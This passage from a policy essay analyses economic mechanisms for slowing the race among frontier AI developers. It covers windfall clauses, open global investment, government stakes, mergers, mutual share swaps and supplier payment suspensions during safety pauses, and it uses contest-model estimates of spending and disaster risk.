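The clause could also slow a race, because a smaller prize is worth less effort. If the winner had to give away 20% of the prize, each developer would spend 20% less in the proportional contest, regardless of how many were competing. Losing might also matter less to a company if the winner had promised to share.

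However, the clause applies only to trillion-dollar profits, which a developer may never make. Anthropic's total revenue was running at $68 billion a year in the third quarter of 2026. A promise about such large profits would hardly affect a developer racing for next year's customers, and a developer that refused to sign would have more to gain from winning than those that signed.

### Companies that anyone can buy into

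The philosopher Nick Bostrom wants rival countries to be able to buy into the companies that build AGI. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) describes one or more developers with shareholders around the world, including foreign governments. A country could own up to perhaps 20% of a developer. The developer could also give some shares far more votes than others and reserve them for citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI, which would reward cooperation on safety.

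Under the contest formula, a foreign government that owned 20% of the leading company and ran an equally strong AI project of its own would spend 21% less on that project, and total spending would fall by 11%. But a government may want powerful AI mainly for its armed forces. If winning were worth five times as much to the government as to the company, the same stake would reduce the government's gain from winning by only 4%.

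Bostrom accepts that China and other rivals might continue their own projects even if they had large investments in American companies. He expects their shareholdings to reduce their urgency only slightly, unless it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was extremely dangerous. But he thinks a US government project that excluded foreigners altogether would give them an even stronger reason to race.

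Anthropic's stock market listing moved it toward Bostrom's model, since the public can now buy its voting shares. But foreign buyers can't gain much influence while the founders' company holds 50.1% of the vote.

### A government stake

In July 2026, The Jakarta Post carried a Reuters report that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government a 5 percent stake in the company. Moon (2026) reported that other leading AI companies would do the same under the proposal. The government would then be a common owner of the main American developers.

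Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a much larger stake two weeks earlier. His bill would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax and put it in a public fund, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The bill would apply to AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, Fortune (2026) reported. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block decisions it thought would harm the public. Sanders said Americans "must have the ability to slow it down".

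A 50% government stake in each developer would slow a race much more than a 5% stake. Suppose the government owns 5% of each of two developers, a different private owner holds the rest of each, and control is proportional to shares. Under the formula that Vives restates, each developer's managers would value a dollar of the other's profits at 0.3 cents. With a 50% stake, they would value it at 50 cents, and both developers would halve their spending in the two-company contest. This assumes that the government votes to maximize its profits. The commission in Sanders' bill could slow the developers more directly by voting against their plans.

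A government that owns AI companies also has a reason to let them hurry. Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, noted that ownership could conflict with the government's role as regulator. If the government delayed an unsafe model, it would lower the value of its own shares. Sanders' fund could pay every American more than $1,000 a year, and voters who relied on that money might oppose a pause that reduced it. Critics quoted by The Center Square expect the bill to weaken American companies and send AI work abroad, where the commission would have no votes.

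The bill would also make large companies separate their AI businesses from their other businesses. If Amazon's cloud business ended up on the non-AI side, it would become a supplier with no models of its own that gains from every extra dollar developers spend on compute.

### Merge the developers or keep them apart

Merging the leading developers would remove the rivalry between them. Altman described such a merger to OpenAI employees in October 2026 as one of three proposals for developing AI safely, according to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*. Huxiu's Chinese account of that report, *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026), describes the other two as an international inspection agency and a single company strong enough to stop everyone else. Altman preferred the agency and rejected the single dominant company, but he said OpenAI could not give up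 its competitive edge while it waited for others to agree.

AI Impacts' *Horizontal and Vertical Integration* argues for merging rivals while keeping their suppliers independent. In its example, one company makes the chips, another collects the data, a third trains the models, and so on. None of them has a direct competitor, so any of them could slow development by holding back. If one company did everything, safety would depend on that company alone.

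Cross-investment has come closer to encouraging a race than slowing one. Google and Amazon own part of Anthropic and are its two biggest cloud suppliers, but they also build their own models, and all three companies still compete. If either Google or Amazon became worried about AI, it would have to weigh that concern against its cloud revenue, its Anthropic shares and its own models.

In the models used earlier, the last merger seems to matter most. The table uses the proportional contest with a prize of 100, and the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' safety model with enmity set to 1 and the weight of capability set to 0.5.

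| Equal developers | Total spending | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 75 | 88% |
| 3 | 67 | 83% |
| 2 | 50 | 75% |
| 1 | Close to 0 | 0% |

The last row understates the risk, because a company with no rivals can still make a fatal mistake. If two of four developers merge, the risk falls by only about four percentage points. A merger might help more if the combined company gained a long lead over its rivals, since a secure leader has less reason to cut corners.

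The opposing view is that rivals hold each other accountable. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued that competition gives people choice and helps prevent concentration of power. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's aim as a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety as well as capability. OpenAI and Anthropic have each tested the other's models, a check that would disappear if they merged. But Amodei also warns that commercial incentives can start a race to the bottom, and calls for slower progress.

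A merged company might not stay together either. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start their own company. In *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, Murgia (2026) blames the split between the two companies for the racing that followed. Researchers who disagreed with a merged company's leaders could also leave and raise money for another rival.

A partial merger therefore gives up an independent check on safety for a small reduction in racing. A merger of all developers would reduce racing far more, but it would have to include Chinese developers, and governments would have to trust one company with enormous power. A share swap is a better starting point for two companies negotiating between themselves because they can increase it or end it later.

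### Mutual or one-way, and how large

Mutual stakes suit developers that are roughly equal. In the proportional contest, they reduce total spending almost twice as much as a one-way stake of the same size. They also remove the need to predict which developer will lead in three years.

If one company is clearly ahead and even a small lead wins the market, a follower's stake in the leader can slow the race more than mutual stakes. In the same all-pay auction, the follower's stake cuts total effort by 22%, while mutual stakes of 14% cut it by 17%. The leader's shares in the follower make the contest closer, which offsets part of the benefit.

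Mutual stakes also give both companies a reason to raise prices. A competition authority could suspect that this was the real purpose, and the companies would find it hard to prove otherwise. Suspicion is already common. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reported that many people suspected ulterior motives when OpenAI revealed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on safety.

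The main argument for large stakes is that small ones do little. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two developers would have to own half of each other to reduce the risk of disaster from 75% to 50%, and three-quarters of each other to eliminate it. But as the stakes grow, the arrangement looks more like a merger, and the original shareholders keep less of their own company. Stakes of 15% to 25% are large enough to matter and still leave the original shareholders owning most of each company.

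The companies must also keep the shares. A developer that sells them, or uses financial contracts to cancel out gains and losses on them, has the same reason to race as before. New funding rounds can shrink a stake, as they did with Microsoft's in OpenAI.

### Votes and information

Voting shares would let an investor oppose a dangerous release, but a rival investor could also use its votes to delay a safe product that threatened its own. Non-voting shares avoid this problem, and the developer can instead give a safety veto to people with no financial stake in the company, such as the trustees who elect most of Anthropic's board.

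Each developer needs proof that the other is keeping its promises, but the proof should not help it copy the other or reveal that the two are almost level. An outside evaluator can check both and tell each developer only whether the other is within the agreed limits.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are setting up a standards body for frontier AI that might be able to do this. According to Huxiu, they expect to launch it around the end of 2026 but disagree about whether it should test models itself or leave that to others. If the companies paid for it and chose its staff, Karpf's objection that the industry should not police itself would apply. Karpf also points out that Anthropic called for a slowdown while it was ahead, when a slowdown could protect its position.

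### Spending commitments during a pause

A safety pause would not reduce the minimum payments that Anthropic owes Amazon and Google. A suspension clause would stop the payments during a pause and extend the contract by the same length of time.

A pause in payments may cost suppliers only a modest amount, though they would object that they have already built the data centers. Amazon's minimum averages $11 billion a year for ten years, which is worth about $81 billion today at an interest rate of 6%. Delaying every payment by six months would reduce that value by about $2.3 billion. Anthropic could pay Amazon that amount as interest and still end the pause with about $3.2 billion more in cash than if it had kept paying as normal.

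A suspension clause also needs limits:

- **Who declares the pause.** A developer that was short of money could call a pause to avoid its bills, so an outsider should decide.
- **What stops.** The developer still needs chips to serve customers and do safety research. Only payments for training more capable models should stop.
- **What happens to idle chips.** The contract should stop Amazon from renting them to OpenAI. Such a ban would cost Amazon more than the interest, and Anthropic would probably have to pay for it.
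- **How much the developer can order.** An easy way out of a contract might encourage a developer to order more chips in the first place, so the contract should cap the capacity it can suspend.

The investor's funding needs similar protection. The revenue targets attached to Google's financing, for example, should move back by the length of the pause.

### Sample terms for two equal developers

These terms combine the choices above. Lawyers would have to adapt them, and competition authorities could still object to the joint pause.

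1. **Share swap.** Each developer issues non-voting shares to the other until each owns 20% of the other. No cash changes hands, so neither can use the deal to buy more chips.
2. **Holding period.** For ten years, neither developer may sell the shares or cancel out their gains and losses. Each may buy more shares to keep its stake at 20% after a new funding round.
3. **Pay.** The people who set research budgets and approve releases receive a fifth of their share awards in the other developer's shares.
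4. **Evaluator.** An independent evaluator checks chip use at every supplier, large training runs and safety tests. It reports only whether each developer is within the limits.
5. **Pause.** Each developer signs a separate contract with the evaluator, which can order both to stop training more capable models if either one's model fails an agreed test.
6. **Suppliers.** During a pause, minimum payments for training stop and the contracts run longer. Suppliers may not rent the idle chips to other frontier developers.
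7. **New members.** Any developer that accepts the terms can join by swapping shares with the existing members.

In the proportional contest, the share swap cuts each developer's spending by 20%, from 25 to 20. The risk of disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model falls from 75% to 69%. The spending cut is small compared with the industry's growth. At the rate Alphabet's capital spending grew in 2025, the developers would reverse the cut in about five months.

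The effect is much smaller if others stay out. If only two of four equal developers sign, they spend 12% less and the other two spend 6% more, so total spending falls by only 3%, or about three weeks of growth. If all four joined and each still gave up 20% of its shares, divided equally among the other three, total spending would fall by 6.7%. Spreading the shares among many rivals is therefore better than concentrating them in one, which is the reason for the last term. Developers in China may be unable or unwilling to join, and the swap gives them no reason to slow down.

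Founders may also care more about winning than about money. Altman has written that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", Euronews reported. If half the value of winning isn't financial, the swap reduces spending by 10% instead of 20% in the two-company case. Paying executives in a rival's shares won't make a founder less eager to be first, so these terms rely on the evaluator when the danger is greatest.

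The suspension clause reduces a developer's loss from pausing more than the swap does. The table shows how much a developer loses if it cuts its spending by 40% while its rival carries on as before, with a prize of 100.

| Terms | Loss from slowing down alone |
|---|---|
| No swap, fixed payments | 12.5 |
| 20% swap, fixed payments | 10 |
| No swap, payments suspended | 2.5 |
| 20% swap, payments suspended | 2 |

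A developer can also ask a supplier for a suspension clause without making an agreement with a rival, unless the supplier is itself a rival. Amazon and Google might ask for little in return for granting Anthropic such a clause, because a pause at Anthropic would give their own models time to catch up. To slow the whole race and not just Anthropic, the clause would have to commit Amazon and Google to pausing too.
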